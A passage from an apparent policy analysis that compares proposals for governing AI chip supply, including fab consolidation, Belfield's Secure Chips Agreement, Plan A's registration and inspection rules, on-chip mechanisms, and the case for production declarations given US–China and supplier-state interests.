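Some proposals would restrict supply much more severely. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A prefers a variant that slows AI mainly by heavily restricting the supply of computing power, and thinks it could gain 15–30 years. The Real Artificial Intelligence's *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes removing both the advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. The notes to the draft treaty discuss banning new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling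 prove infeasible.

According to the notes, even a complete ban would need inspectors to confirm that fabs had closed or were making only other kinds of chips. They might have to visit every fab capable of making AI chips, and there are more of those than fabs that actually make them.

Consolidation would have a similar problem. Scher and colleagues propose moving existing AI chips into monitored data centres, and an agreement could likewise restrict production to a few licensed plants. In the central case for 2032, for example, licences for Tainan, Phoenix, Kaohsiung and Taichung would cover 72% of production, and the other 28% would have to move or stop. Inspectors would then count output at fewer plants. But unlicensed fabs such as Kumamoto could still make phone chips on N3, so inspectors would also need access to those fabs to check that they made no accelerators.

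Consolidation would also leave the world's supply more exposed to an earthquake or a blockade. The draft treaty's milder rule would require a plant to stop making AI chips until inspectors can monitor it. That avoids most of these problems because it gives companies a reason to admit inspectors without limiting where they build.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows parties to export nuclear material and processing equipment only to states that accept IAEA safeguards. Parties to the chip agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that failed to meet the safety rules of a new International AI Agency. A state that came into compliance could buy chips again.

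Belfield would build up to this in four phases:

1. The United States and its allies give each advanced chip a unique identifier and record transfers in a registry. At a minimum, the registry could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip. Auditors visit a random selection of suppliers, from fabs to data centres.
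3. New chips must include security features, such as a way to verify their location.
4. Parties stop supplying states that do not take part in the international agency.

Belfield's agreement would restrict access to chips without limiting the number of fabs. It relies on existing concentration and does little to preserve it, although he would also control the very advanced equipment needed to make the chips. He says only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have to take part. He considered their position unlikely to change for the foreseeable future, because companies had spent decades and trillions of dollars building the supply chain.

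That judgement still holds for EUV machines and most logic chips, but it is weaker for the states he would leave outside the agreement. He expected members to produce all of the latest AI chips, which would let them require security features on every chip. Huawei already ships accelerators made in China, and members could not impose a feature on those. The suggested registry would also miss Huawei, along with AMD.

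### The production rules in Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, AI chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the United States or China halt a data centre's work.

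None of those production rules limits the number of factories. Plan A slows dangerous research while companies continue to build data centres, so it depends more on tracking where chips come from than on keeping the number of chipmakers small.

Astral Codex Ten compares the rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, whose makers also have to register and admit inspectors. Its guess is that chip prices would rise by a few percent, and it suggests that chip factories would be easier to regulate than drug factories because there are fewer of them. The comparison helps answer the claim that factory inspections amount to mass surveillance, but it is less useful for assessing the risk of cheating, because drug regulators don't usually have to worry that a foreign government is hiding a factory.

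Plan A's main rules don't cover phones and laptops. Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, so it would regulate consumer chips only if their production approached about twice the current level. Governments could then limit production with tradable permits or require designs that cannot train AI. At that point, many more fabs might have to report.

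Friedman doubts Plan A's schedule, under which about 99% of the world's AI computing power would be accounted for within roughly three years. By the plan's own assessment, core work on inspections and reporting has not started or is behind. Registering factories is one of the easier parts, since governments know where the large ones are.

### Ansari's timing argument

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. One is a secure on-chip meter that counts calculations. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but software can access them, and Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist cheating.

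Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would then take about four years for enough chips with them to enter use. If work began in January 2027, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can require new features most easily while a few companies make all the chips, and Ansari warns that this period may last about as long as the work.

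The central forecast supports only part of the warning. TSMC still makes 84% of new AI computing power in 2032, so it could refuse to manufacture most chips that lacked the feature. But China makes 6% by then, and pressure on TSMC would do little to make Huawei include the feature, even though a treaty with China is the main reason for wanting it.

Deployment takes years because old chips stay in use. Suppose production, measured in computing power, has doubled every year and nobody retires a chip. The table shows how much of the world's total would come from chips made before a new rule took effect.

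| Years after the rule starts | If production keeps doubling | If a cap holds production level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 13% | 40% |
| 4 | 6% | 33% |

A cap on production would therefore slow the spread of on-chip mechanisms. An agreement that included both would have to require old chips to be replaced or gathered in monitored data centres.

Ansari's problem mostly does not apply to declarations, because they need no new chips. Inspectors can count wafers, dies and HBM stacks with existing methods and read the identifiers already on the dies. They also do not need to verify that a fab built a security feature correctly. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) find in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique protects well enough against tampering during design and manufacture. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest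 for the most critical chips.

Delay still matters for declarations, because in the table's example the unrecorded stock doubles with each year that governments wait. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, makes the same point about a US–China deal and adds that China is meanwhile building its own supply chain. He proposes that the United States start a registry of the production and location of AI chips now, using intelligence work abroad and its existing legal powers at home. China could compile its own registry, and the two countries could later compare them.

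Declarations can't entirely replace on-chip mechanisms, since a production count doesn't show how the chips are used. But declarations could start while engineers are still developing those mechanisms. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects early research and policy work to improve the prospects for later agreements by reducing their costs and the security concerns they raise.

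### Governments are paying for more fabs

Current policy works against any attempt to limit the number of chip production sites. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 puts domestic chipmaking at the centre of American AI policy, according to Digital Watch's *US pushes chip manufacturing to boost AI dominance*. In a new legislative proposal, the European Commission (2026) counts more than €52 billion of public and private investment in production facilities. These governments are paying to reduce the risk of losing access to Taiwanese chips, and a treaty that kept production in Taiwan would preserve that risk.

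Governments have shown more interest in tracking chips after they leave the fab. The Action Plan suggests verifying chips' location to keep them out of blacklisted destinations. Astral Codex Ten describes American rules from January 2026 for selling certain chips to China, which require chipmakers to check their customers and have an outside laboratory test the chips' performance. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for the United Nations, lists control over the movement of AI hardware as one way to verify what developers do.

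A duty to declare would fit these policies much better than a limit on sites. A government could attach the duty to its subsidies. CHIPS Act grants already limit how far recipients can expand advanced production in China for ten years, so requiring plants to report their output would not be a large step. The requirement would create records in a common form before states had agreed on a treaty, though it would not by itself give inspectors access.

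### What China and the supplier states would accept

Friedman's main objection is that the US and China could share a fear of AI without agreeing on who keeps the lead. Washington would probably reject a deal that let China catch up, and Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. He thinks Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer a weaker industry that they control.

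This is a serious problem for caps and equipment limits. A cap based on current shares would hold China below 5% of the world's new AI computing power. The United States could offer to sell China more chips in exchange, and the draft treaty's presumption in favour of chip sales would allow that. China would then have more computing power but would depend on foreign factories, which its self-reliance policy is meant to prevent.

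Declaration would not fix anyone's share, but China could still object because Washington could use accurate figures for yield and equipment to see where further export controls would hurt most. Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral verifiers and ways to share data while protecting secrets. China might also want the United States to promise not to tighten its controls during the agreement. Friedman himself thinks notifications, limited inspections and conditional relief from export controls could be worthwhile.

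He also faults Plan A for treating Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as minor complications. All of them could bargain for money or security guarantees, and a rule limiting production elsewhere would strengthen those that already had production. Taiwan might welcome such a rule because the world's need for its chips gives other countries a reason to protect it. Japan would not welcome it, because it has put trillions of yen into Rapidus.

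Belfield expects a different complaint, that his agreement would divide states into those allowed advanced chips and those denied them, as critics say the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does with weapons. He says Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent this. He replies that export controls already restrict chips worldwide, and that his plan at least offers China a way to regain access. This reply is more convincing for China than for a country that can already buy most of the chips it wants.

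### Protection for incumbents and incentives for rivals

A cap or a ban on new sites would protect TSMC from competition. TSMC could then raise prices further, since demand already exceeds supply, and would have less reason to invest. Negotiators could reserve part of a cap for new companies or auction the right to produce, but either method would add declarants and partly defeat the purpose of the cap.

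Declarations would favour incumbents only slightly. At the staffing assumed earlier, inspecting a logic fab would cost about $9 million a year. That is small compared with the cost of the fab, but TSMC could afford it more easily than Rapidus could. The inspection agency could pay for inspections instead. A newcomer might worry more about leaks because it has fewer secrets and relies on them more.

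Limits might also encourage the rival supply chains they are meant to prevent. Belfield accepts that the agreement he proposes would give excluded states a reason to smuggle chips, develop algorithms that need less computing power and build their own chip industries. But he argues that existing export controls already create those incentives, and that a domestic supply was years if not decades away when he wrote. China's progress since 2024 fits the slower end of that range for frontier chips, but not for high-bandwidth memory, which CXMT is already starting to make.

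His answer also covers only the states that export controls already restrict. If an agreement denied equipment to more countries, more countries would have a reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers once those companies had equipment to sell. A state would have much less reason to buy from them if it could keep its fab by declaring it.
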